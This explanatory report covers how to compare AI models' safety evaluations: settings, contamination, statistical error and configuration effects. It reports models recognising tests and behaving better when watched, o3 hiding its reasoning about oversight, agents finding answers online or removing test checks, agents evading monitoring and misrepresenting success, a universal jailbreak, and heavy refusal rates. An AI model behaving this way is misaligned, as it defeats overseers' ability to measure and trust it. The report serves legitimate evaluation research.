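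Access to web browsing can change how models compare on factual accuracy. In OpenAI's tests without browsing, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered far more of them and made far more false statements. OpenAI noted that the models do extremely well on these questions with browsing on, so the contrast would probably be much smaller in an app that searches the web. The results without browsing therefore don't establish that one company builds cautious models and the other builds reckless ones.

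### The dispute over election answers

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search products. The testers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) reported that in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated and 5.9% could mislead a voter. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

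In the NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of a nonprofit's test used Anthropic's developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web version.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. Most voters who ask Claude about a deadline presumably use the app, which might search the web or direct them to an official site when the bare interface would not. Repeating the questions on the web version is the right way to find out. The strength of that check depends on its size, and Gardner gives no separate error rates for the web version and the bare interface.

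If the testers put 100 questions to the web version and a third of the answers were wrong, its true error rate would probably lie between 24% and 43%. The testers could then rule out that the web version makes half as many errors as the developer interface, but not that it makes a fifth fewer. Even with a fifth fewer errors, Claude would still have a higher error rate than ChatGPT's one in ten.

Calculating a precise ratio between the chatbots would require a similar check of the others. Google's AI Overviews, one of the seven products, appears on search pages, so voters use it only with Google's own settings. If the aim is to tell voters which product to trust, the testers should use the consumer version of all seven. A company building its own voter-information service on a developer interface would instead need results from that interface, even if some safeguards are off there.

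### Identical or recommended settings

Testers can give every model identical settings or run each model as its developer recommends. Both approaches are defensible, but they can produce different rankings.

The best argument for identical settings is that when two models get the same system prompt, tools and filters, a difference too large for chance is much more likely to come from the models themselves. No developer can improve its result by recommending a special setup, and other testers can repeat the work. Identical settings suit research questions, such as whether one company's training produces more reliable refusals than another's. For controlled comparisons, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and using either one shared setup or a few standard ones chosen in advance.

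It is hard to test models under identical settings when their interfaces differ. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI asked models to act as mathematics tutors who guide students without giving away the answer, while simulated students tried to persuade them to reveal it. OpenAI's interface has two places for standing instructions, a system message and a developer message, but Anthropic's has no equivalent of the developer message. OpenAI left the developer message out of the main results to make the comparison more direct, so those results omitted a protection that its customers can use. With the developer message, GPT-4.1's score rose to above 0.75 and o3's was over 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

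A shared setup can also suit one model better than another, as Anthropic's text-based tools may have done. OpenAI suggests its own coding program, Codex CLI, as a shared setup for coding agents, but OpenAI's models are presumably better adapted to it than other developers' models are.

The argument for recommended settings is that developers design a model, its system prompt and its safeguards to work together, and that most customers use them that way. A tester who changes them may measure the effect of a poor setup. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. This standard suits buyers and regulators, who want to know how safe a product is in normal use. Its weakness, as with recommended temperatures, is that each developer chooses part of its own test. A developer could recommend a very strict system prompt that makes its model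 look safe in a test, but that customers remove because it annoys them.

Suppose that two models have these violation rates:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 10% | 20% |
| Developer's recommended prompt | 8% | 4% |

Model X looks twice as safe as Y under identical settings, but half as safe under recommended ones. If the same share *s* of real use keeps the recommended prompt for both models, the average rates are 10 − 2*s* for X and 20 − 16*s* for Y, in percentage points. These are equal when *s* is 10 ÷ 14, or about 71%, so Y is the safer choice only if more than 71% of use keeps the recommended prompt. A hospital that controls its own software can make sure the prompt stays in place, but a company that sells access to thousands of other developers can't.

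Testing both models under both standards doubles the number of runs, but it lets readers find the result that fits their case. It also shows how sensitive each model is to its instructions, which testing under only one standard would not show.

Neither standard is enough for a claim about determined attackers, because attackers choose their own settings. For tests of safeguards, OpenAI recommends using the strongest credible attack within a stated budget and gives an example from the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that works on many different requests. They then built a program that reapplied the pattern throughout a long task, even after the safeguards had blocked a step. A comparison of how well models resist misuse should therefore test each model in the weakest configuration an attacker can get, which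 is the least protected interface OpenAI offers them for GPT-5.5 and weights with the refusals removed for GLM-5.2.

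## Models that have seen the test or recognise it

A model can do well on a safety test for reasons that have little to do with its ordinary behaviour. Its developer may have trained it on the test's prompts or close copies, so that it refuses those prompts but not similar ones. Or the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Either problem can distort a model's violation rate, and a comparison suffers most when one developer's model has seen more of the test than another's or recognises it more often.

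### Test prompts in the training data

Public prompts get copied into papers, code repositories and websites, and developers collect training data from all of these. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests by showing them examples, and published safety benchmarks are a convenient source of these.

Suppose two models both comply with 12% of harmful requests they have never seen. Model A saw half of a public test's prompts in training and learned to refuse all of those, while model B saw none. On the public test, A complies with 6% of the prompts and B with 12%, so A looks twice as safe.

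Testers can check for this by writing new prompts after both developers have finished training, matching the old ones in subject and difficulty. A's rate would rise from 6% to 12% on the new prompts, and B's would stay at 12%. If both rates rose by a similar amount, the new prompts would probably just be harder.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 allows a rough version of this check, though for capability. DeepSeek trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points (74% to 79%) on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, and by 16 points on PortBench, CAISI's private software test. A wider gap on the private test is what we would expect if DeepSeek had trained on the public items. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored 73% and 41%, much like DeepSeek's 74% and 44%. The gap may be wider on PortBench, which asks models to rewrite programs in another language, because it separates strong models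 from weaker ones better.

### Agents that look up the answers

An agent with internet access can also find the answers during the test, even if they weren't in its training data. In late 2025, CAISI searched the logs of its own capability tests for this. An AI tool flagged suspicious runs, and people checked the ones it flagged. One of the tests was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions, and many of the puzzles have solutions online. The bugs in SWE-bench Verified come from real software and have since been fixed, so an agent can read the fix in a newer version.

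| Model | Cybench runs solved with an online solution | SWE-bench Verified runs solved by reading the later fix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 |
| o3 | 1 | 2 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 0 | 0 |

Giving every model the same internet access therefore didn't give them equal access to the answers. The effect on SWE-bench Verified was tiny, at two of 498 tasks, or 0.4 percentage points. It could matter more on Cybench, where three of 40 tasks would be 7.5 points if GPT-5 had tried each task once. But CAISI ran some models more often than others, so the Cybench counts are not rates, and it warns that its tool may have missed cases. Looking up answers on a hacking test also makes a model seem more dangerous.

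Cutting off internet access would stop most of this but not other kinds of cheating. On five SWE-bench Verified tasks, o4-mini passed by removing checks or adding code for the test cases, without properly fixing the bug. On a test of exploiting known software flaws, Opus 4 and four OpenAI models produced the required effect without using the intended flaw. GPT-4o, for example, knocked a server offline by sending it endless random data.

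Recognising a test can lead a model to look up the answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Opus 4.6 recognised a web-research test and decrypted its answers. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026), the model guessed the benchmark from the questions, which were unusually specific and combined many conditions.

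### How recognition changes a comparison

Suppose that a model recognises a share *r* of test runs as tests. Its observed violation rate is then

*r* × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − *r*) × (rate when it does not).

Take two models that both behave unsafely in 22% of runs when they don't recognise the test and in 2% when they do. They differ only in how often they recognise it:

| | Model A | Model B |
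|---|---|---|
| Share of runs recognised (*r*) | 20% | 80% |
| Contribution of recognised runs | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Contribution of other runs | 17.6% | 4.4% |
| Observed violation rate | 18% | 6% |

Model B looks three times as safe as model A on the test, but in real use both would behave unsafely about 22% of the time if they rarely mistake real use for a test. Such mistakes seem rare for at least some models. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic research that found internal signs of test recognition in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

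### How often models recognise tests

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) describes the company's fixed tests, its monitoring of models in training and use, and its adversarial audits. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect.

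In *EvalDetectBench*, the broadest comparison across developers, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of 413 test runs and 333 real conversations and coding sessions, and asked which were tests. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test run as more test-like than a random real session, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored 0.83, 0.87 and 0.89, each the highest for its developer, while four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81.

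The trend within each developer's models is more convincing than the ranking between developers. Li and colleagues found that a set of questions that worked well for one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08, more than the gap between the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models. They chose questions separately for each model to reduce this problem. Every model also tended to rate real conversations written by Claude as more natural than those written by GPT or Gemini, so the mix of conversations affected the scores too.

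These scores measure whether a model can spot a test when asked, so they are not values of *r*, because a model may never consider the question during a test. Other studies have counted how often models raise it themselves. Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, put Chinese models in fictional situations that threatened their goals or continued operation. MEXC gives recognition rates of 60% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, 39% for Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and says that the researchers linked DeepSeek's low figure to weaker reasoning, not better alignment. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that within months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as US models.

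Differences of this size could easily distort a comparison. If all three models misbehaved in 30% of unrecognised runs and never in recognised ones, their observed rates would be 12%, 18% and 25%, and Kimi would look twice as safe as DeepSeek.

The rates also depend on what the testers count. In LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, Kimi-K3 referred to the test setup in about 61% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28%. Those figures count any mention of a grader or a reference solution, so they can include runs in which the model did not conclude that somebody was testing its safety.

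### Recognition that models do not mention

Most of these counts rely on what a model writes in its answer or its reasoning. OpenAI found that the share of safety-test runs in which o3 wrote that it was in a safety test rose from 2% to 20.6% while it was being trained to be more capable, before any safety training. Reviewers had to read many transcripts to find some of these remarks, because the model had begun using words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be checking its work.

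A fall in such remarks is hard to interpret. In one scenario that gave o3 an incentive to falsify records, o3 reasoned about graders and oversight in 54.9% of runs late in that training and in 2.7% of runs once released, while its misbehaviour rate fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

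Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for signs that it recognises a test, even when it doesn't say so in its output. In the Anthropic work that Vishwarupe and colleagues cite, these internal signs appeared on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and in 16% of a destructive-coding test. Written recognition appeared in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment test of Opus 4.7. Because these figures come from different tests, the gap between them does not measure how much recognition goes unwritten.

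cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, takes up Anthropic's more recent figures. They give the share of audit transcripts in which internal signs of recognition were linked to a choice that the model made. This was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how far the recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement on closed models, so there is no matching figure for GPT or Gemini.

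### Recognition does not always make a model look safer

Vishwarupe and colleagues describe experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which covert misbehaviour rose when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested and fell when they introduced such reasoning. In an experiment quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Anthropic suppressed one internal signal of being tested in its own model, which then misbehaved moderately more often. Random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the increase. With the signal suppressed, the model misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 normally did, but those two models might also have misbehaved more under the same suppression.

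Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern at OpenAI. They studied how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models made the right choice less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved its results substantially, while naming a wrong objective made them substantially worse. The models that most often guessed the objective wrongly had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

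Recognising a test can make the safer of two models look worse, if that model often misreads what the test is for. It can also greatly exaggerate a real difference between models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran two Claude models on a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without telling them in an opening line that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

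| | Fable 5.1 cheats | Fable 5.2 cheats | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 1.7 |
| With the line | 53% | 7% | 7.6 |

peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one task. But the result fits with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the line also hints at what the benchmark measures.

### What the remedies cost

Keeping test items private makes it harder for developers to train on them. But it also stops outsiders from checking whether the prompts are harmful or suit one model better than another, which was part of Hartford's complaint about CAISI. Test items also become less private with use. CAISI notes that one of its non-public tests is only "semi-private", because a few third parties may have seen the items. Testing most closed models means sending the items to servers the tester doesn't control, so the developers of those models may get more chances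 to see them.

Fresh items are a good compromise. Testers write them after the models' training has ended, keep them private during the test and publish them afterwards. Readers can then inspect every item, but the testers have to write a new set for the next round and run the older models on it again. Models may still recognise private or fresh items as a test, since even a newly written prompt can look like one.

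Testers can make a test harder for a model to recognise by building scenarios from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI takes real conversations, with identifying details removed, and has a new model continue them. This works best for a company's own models. A rival's model would have to continue conversations begun by an OpenAI model, and Li and colleagues found that the original model's style remained detectable even after another model had rewritten the last nine messages. Companies also can't easily publish users' conversations, so outsiders have to trust the results.

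Researchers can also study real use, where there is no test for a model to recognise. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset. About 2% contained severe cases of the agent evading monitoring, and about 2% contained severe cases of it misrepresenting its success. But people choose a model for each task, so differences between models in such data may come from their users and tasks.

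The most informative remedy for comparing models is to run the same tasks twice on each one, once in the usual test format and once in a setting that looks like ordinary work. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a procedure for this, which begins by having people try to tell the two versions apart without knowing which is which. The difference between a model's results on the two versions estimates how much the test format affects it. The method is expensive, and some tasks have no realistic version. Publishing the clues that reveal a test would also help developers train their models to respond to them.

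### Why reweighting cannot remove the bias

Reweighting the categories of prompts can correct for a test with, say, too many questions about weapons, but not for a model recognising the test. If models A and B give unsafe responses to 18% and 6% of prompts in every category, B will look three times as safe under any weighting, even if its lower rate comes from recognising the test.

The observed rate cannot be corrected without more information. B's 6% could mean that it never recognises the test and is unsafe in 6% of runs, or that it recognises the test in 90% of runs, behaves safely in all of those and is unsafe in 60% of the rest. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove more generally that an average over test-like and ordinary settings cannot reveal the difference in behaviour between them, however many runs it includes.

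Discarding the runs in which a model mentions the test does not solve the problem either. Suppose that A and B each mention it in half of the runs they recognise as tests. Without those runs, A's rate is 19.8% and B's is 8.7%, so B still looks 2.3 times as safe. If B never mentioned the test and A still did, the ratio would rise to 3.3. The discarded runs may also use different kinds of prompts from the rest, because obviously artificial scenarios are easier to recognise.

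## Statistical error and variation across test settings

A test with good prompts and an accurate grader would still give a slightly different result each time, because it samples only some of the possible prompts and answers. Statisticians can estimate the size of this chance error, and running more prompts reduces it. Measuring how the result would change under different settings takes a different kind of experiment, because running more prompts does not show this.

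### The interval around a risk ratio

Suppose one model gives 24 unsafe answers to 200 prompts and another gives 2. The rates are 12% and 1%, so the risk ratio is 12. One more unsafe answer from the safer model would lower the ratio to 8, and one fewer would raise it to 24.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated tests. For a ratio, statisticians calculate it on a logarithmic scale. A ratio cannot fall below zero but can rise without limit, so chance errors are lopsided on the ordinary scale and roughly symmetrical on the logarithmic one. If the models give *a* and *b* unsafe answers to *n*₁ and *n*₂ prompts, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is

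√(1/*a* − 1/*n*₁ + 1/*b* − 1/*n*₂).

In the example, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(1/24 − 1/200 + 1/2 − 1/200), or 0.73. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which is 1.43 on the logarithmic scale. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^1.43, or about 4.2, converts this back to an interval from 2.9 to 50.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 1/2 term, which represents the safer model's two unsafe answers. If the unsafe rates stayed the same, running the weaker model on 2,000 prompts would barely narrow the interval, to between 3.0 and 48, while running the safer model on 2,000 prompts would narrow it to between 6.8 and 21. The original data give a much more precise estimate of the risk difference, 11 percentage points with a margin of about 5.

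### Zero failures and small samples

If the safer model had given no unsafe answers, the ratio would be undefined, but the model's true rate of unsafe answers could still be above zero. A model with a true rate of *p* has a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of giving no unsafe answers to *n* independent prompts. This probability is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* prompts with no unsafe answers, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n* (the rule of three). That upper limit is about 10% after 30 prompts and 1.5% after 200.

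The same reasoning applies to refusals. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to build an attack on a browser engine. With so few tasks, the rule slightly overstates the upper limit, but even by the exact calculation the true refusal rate could be as high as 26%.

The usual margin of error for a rate is 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ *n*), which is zero when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has a 13% chance of passing every prompt in a 200-prompt test, and the formula would then give a failure rate of 0% with no margin of error.

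*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated 80,000 small tests to see how often 95% intervals from the usual formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), contain the true value. With 100 questions, the intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so less often. For tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, the paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is available in standard software. For 2 unsafe answers in 200, the Wilson interval is 0.3% to 3.6%, while the usual formula gives −0.4% to 2.4%, which includes impossible negative rates.

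The number of prompts a test needs depends on the size of the difference it has to detect. Fewer than 100 per model are usually enough to tell a rate of 12% from a rate of 1%, but an 80% chance of telling 2% from 1% takes about 2,300 per model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests making this calculation when choosing a benchmark and says testers should use the same graders and scoring for every model. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine governments and the EU. It doesn't cover tests of safeguards or the interpretation of results, so it offers little help with comparing jailbreak rates.

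### Repeated runs of one scenario

The formulas above assume that the runs are independent, but they probably aren't if the 200 runs consist of ten runs of each of 20 scenarios. A model that obeys a planted instruction once will probably obey it again in the same scenario, so a second run adds less information than a run of a new scenario would.

The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance. With *m* runs per scenario, it is

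1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ,

where ρ is 0 if runs of one scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones, and 1 if they always have the same result. With ten runs per scenario and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 200 runs contain as much information as 36 independent ones. The margin of error around a rate of 12% grows from 4.5 to 10.6 points. Running each scenario 100 times would only raise the 36 to 40. Anthropic's coding test, with 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios, therefore gives much less information about new scenarios than 8,000 independent attempts would.

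The standard remedy is to cluster the errors by scenario. If every scenario has the same number of runs, testers can average the runs within each scenario and calculate the standard error from those averages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula that also works when the number of runs varies. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, but on another with about three questions per passage, it was only 10% larger.

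Many published confidence intervals are probably too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing that found standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. A 95% confidence interval that is half as wide as it should be contains the true value only about 67% of the time.

Clustered confidence intervals need a reasonable number of clusters to be reliable. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew sets of 100 mathematics problems, varying the number of templates the problems were based on. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the right value 51% of the time, and clustered intervals contained it 85% of the time. On a software benchmark, clustered intervals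 failed completely when all 40 tasks came from one project, because there was no second project to compare it with.

Qiu proposes estimating ρ from earlier tests. This worked well for single-attempt scores, but much less well for the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, which resembles an attack success rate over many attempts. The value of ρ was about 0.74 for the mathematics templates and under 0.04 for the software projects, so testers can't safely use a value from a different kind of test.

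More runs of the same scenarios help if the claim is only about those scenarios. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A claim that one model is safer than another is nearly always about generalized performance. The paper also demonstrates a mixed model, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty along with each AI model's performance. This method gives narrower intervals but relies on more assumptions.

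### Giving both models the same prompts

When two models answer the same prompts, testers can compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose that model A is unsafe on 60 of 200 prompts and model B on 44, with this overlap:

| | B unsafe | B safe |
|---|---|---|
| A unsafe | 40 | 20 |
| A safe | 4 | 136 |

Model A's risk is 8 percentage points higher than model B's. If the models had answered separate sets of prompts, the 95% interval for this difference would run from about −1 to 17 points, so B might be no safer than A. But both models answered the same 200 prompts, so a paired analysis can compare their results on each one. The models agreed on 176 prompts, which provide little information about which is safer, and A did worse on 20 of the other 24. The paired interval is 3 to 13 points, which excludes zero and so shows a clear difference.

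In Miller's general formula, the squared standard error of the difference is

SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × *r* × SE_A × SE_B,

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' results across prompts. Here *r* is about 0.7. Testers who also run each scenario several times can take the difference between the models within each scenario and then cluster as before.

Pairing helps less when one model rarely fails. In the example with 24 and 2 unsafe answers, the best case for pairing is that the less safe model also failed on both prompts where the safer one failed. Even then, the interval for the ratio would narrow only from 2.9–50 to 3.2–45.

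### How uncertain a rank is

Comparing many models makes it easier to mistake luck for a real difference. If ten equally safe models each have a true violation rate of 5% and answer 200 prompts, the lowest measured rate will be about 2.8% on average and the highest about 7.5%. The best model would look almost three times as safe as the worst. *evalci* (2026) points out that even with a few thousand questions, a 2-point gap between two models is often small enough to be due to chance.

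Ten models make 45 pairs. If testers check each pair at the usual 5% significance level, they will find about two significant differences on average even if the models don't really differ. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of pairs, so that only very clear differences count. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six open models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about their ranking require comparing results question by question and correcting for the number of comparisons.

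A leaderboard can also publish an interval for each model's rank. The testers draw a new set of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and rank all the models on it. After several thousand draws, they report the range that contains a model's rank in 95% of them. A model listed third might have a range from first to seventh. Each draw should keep all models' answers to a prompt together and all runs of a scenario together.

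### Varying several settings together

Confidence intervals like these describe the result under one set of settings. To measure how much the settings matter, testers can use a factorial design, running every model under every combination of the chosen settings, and then divide the variance in the results among the models, the settings and the interactions between them.

The earlier example of two models with and without a system prompt is a small factorial design. Model X had violation rates of 10% without the prompt and 8% with it, and model Y had 20% and 4%. The average of all four is 10.5%. X averages 1.5 points below this and Y 1.5 above. The runs without a prompt average 4.5 points above it and the runs with one 4.5 below. From these averages we would expect X without a prompt to have a rate of 10.5 − 1.5 + 4.5 = 13.5%, but the actual rate is 10%. The missing 3.5 points are the interaction.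 Squaring the three effects gives their shares of the variance:

| Source | Effect | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.5 points | 6% |
| System prompt | 4.5 points | 58% |
| Interaction | 3.5 points | 35% |

The average effect of the system prompt accounts for the largest share of the variation, but it shifts both models equally, so only the interaction between model and system prompt can change which model is safer. With two models and two settings, the order reverses exactly when the interaction effect is larger than the model effect, as it is here.

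### Settings that reverse the order of models

*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested how often this happens with three small open models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B) on five benchmarks covering truthfulness, social bias, hateful language and needless refusals. It varied the wording of the instructions, the randomness of the output, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the scoring method. It scored models either on their written answers or by comparing the probabilities they gave to each possible answer.

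On every benchmark, at least one pair of models changed places. The table shows the pair whose order was least stable on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Configurations against the majority verdict | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 23 of 48 | 48% |
| BBQ | 21 of 48 | 44% |
| ToxiGen | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| XSTest | 14 of 48 | 29% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3 of 12 | 25% |

The maximum possible share is 50%, so choosing a configuration on TruthfulQA was about the same as picking the winner by coin toss. On XSTest, changing the configuration could put the three models in any of the six possible orders.

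Some of the reversals depend on less common settings. On CrowS-Pairs, the reversals disappeared when Li and colleagues left out an instruction to reason step by step. On TruthfulQA, scoring by probabilities alone ranked the models in the same order in all 12 configurations. Chance probably produced some of the reversals too, because any change in order counts, however small the gap, and each benchmark had only about 295 questions.

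Even the choice of testing software can change a model's score. Li and colleagues ran Qwen through three popular testing programs with nominally the same settings. Its scores differed by up to 22 points on TruthfulQA and 23 on BBQ because the programs were scoring different things under the same benchmark name.

The study shows that close results between similar small models can depend on the configuration. It did not test jailbreaks, agents or frontier models.

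### The scaffold study

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran a larger factorial experiment with more capable models. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4, answered four benchmarks directly and through three scaffolds. A scaffold is software that calls a model several times, for example to split up a task or criticise a first answer. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes).

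*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, the first account of the study from early 2026, reported that the choice of benchmark explained 19.3% of the variance and the scaffold 0.4%, and that the models' safety rankings reversed completely between benchmarks. Gringras later removed 2,696 faulty records, including all 2,000 sycophancy answers attributed to Gemini 3 Pro, which had come from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini had the worst sycophancy result of the six models in the first account, so part of the reported reversal came from testing the wrong model. In the October revision, with 60,112 answers left, the benchmark explains 15.1% of the variance and the scaffold 0.5%.

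The 15.1% reflects differences in difficulty between benchmarks. When asked directly, models gave safe answers to only about 34% of the sycophancy questions, compared with 84% of the truthfulness questions. A hard benchmark lowers the scores of all models but does not by itself change their order. The interaction between model and benchmark accounts for more of the variance (1.9%) than the model does (1.5%), so a model's rank still depends a good deal on the benchmark. These shares are all small because the analysis treats each answer as either safe or unsafe, and 78% of the variance remains after accounting for model, benchmark and scaffold.

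Scaffolds also had some large effects despite the 0.5% figure. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts and sends each part to the model in a separate call. It lowered the overall share of safe answers by 7.3 points, apparently in large part because the separate calls no longer included the multiple-choice options. On the sycophancy questions, it cut Opus 4.6's share of safe answers from 49% to 32% and raised Llama 4's from 11% to 30%. The gap between these two models fell from 38 points to about 2, although the average change across models was close to zero.

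The study also shows how pairing can narrow an interval. A scaffold called ReAct, which lets the model use simple tools, lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points. Calculated without pairing, the interval ran from a drop of 1.7 points to a rise of 0.2. Resampling whole questions, with their answers under both setups, gave an interval from a drop of 1.2 points to a drop of 0.2. The effect is probably real but negligible, since the paired interval excludes zero and Gringras had decided in advance that differences under 2 points were too small to matter. Testers who want to claim that two models are equally safe need a limit like this, because a test may find no significant difference only because it was too small.

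### How reliable an average safety score is

Gringras also calculated a reliability coefficient, G, for a model's average score over all the benchmarks and scaffolds. It is

G = V ÷ (V + E),

where V is the variance of the lasting differences between models, and E is the variance in their average scores that comes from the particular benchmarks and scaffolds used. If G is 1, a new set of similar benchmarks and scaffolds would rank the models in the same way. If it is 0, the average scores give no information about the new ranking.

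The first account gave a G of 0.000, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.752. The zero is less exact than it looks because analysts estimate V by subtracting the expected effect of the interactions from the observed differences between models, and normally report a negative result as zero. An interval that reaches 0.752 does not support the first account's conclusion that no overall safety score from these benchmarks had any reliability.

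On the corrected data, G is 0.251, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The estimate implies that lasting differences between models have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, while the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds adds an error of about 4.5 points. The interval is wide because only five models had complete data. Gringras now concludes, more cautiously, that the score could be useless or very good, and so should not decide whether a company releases a model. Using 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise the estimate to 0.51.

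G also depends on which models are in the study. Adding a model much less safe than the others would increase V and could raise G considerably, even if the benchmarks stayed the same.

### Deployment conditions in radiology

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. In some conditions the models saw only the question, and in others they also got retrieved articles or an explanation written by a clinician. A radiologist had marked which wrong answers could seriously harm a patient. The condition explained 45% of the variance in these high-risk errors, and the model's family, such as Llama or Qwen, explained 8%. For accuracy the shares were 43% and 9%, and for dangerous answers given with high confidence they were 38% and 17%.

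These figures understate the importance of the choice of model. Two of the six conditions included explanations written by clinicians who knew the correct answer. High-risk errors fell to 2.6% and 3.5% in those two conditions but stayed between 9.6% and 12.0% in the other four. No hospital could reproduce those two conditions, and without them the share attributed to the condition would be much smaller. The 8% attributed to model family also excludes differences between large and small models of the same family.

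The errors were concentrated in a few questions. When the models saw only the question, more than half of them made a high-risk error on each of the 15 worst questions. Those 15 account for at least a third of all such errors, so replacing a few questions could noticeably change every model's error rate.

### Gaps too large to reverse

None of these three studies was designed to test whether a change of settings could reverse a gap as large as CAISI's 94% versus 8%. *SafetyRepro* used three models of similar size, and most of the models in the scaffold study had similar average scores. A change of settings can much more easily reverse the order of models whose scores are close.

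In the scaffold study, Opus 4.6 had the highest average share of safe answers under all four setups among the five models with complete data, although its lead over the next model ranged from under 2 points to 13. (Gringras used Opus 4.6 to build the testing software, which may have favoured it.) The other four models were within about 6 points of each other without a scaffold, and their order changed between setups. Llama 4, for example, was last of the five without a scaffold and second with map-reduce.

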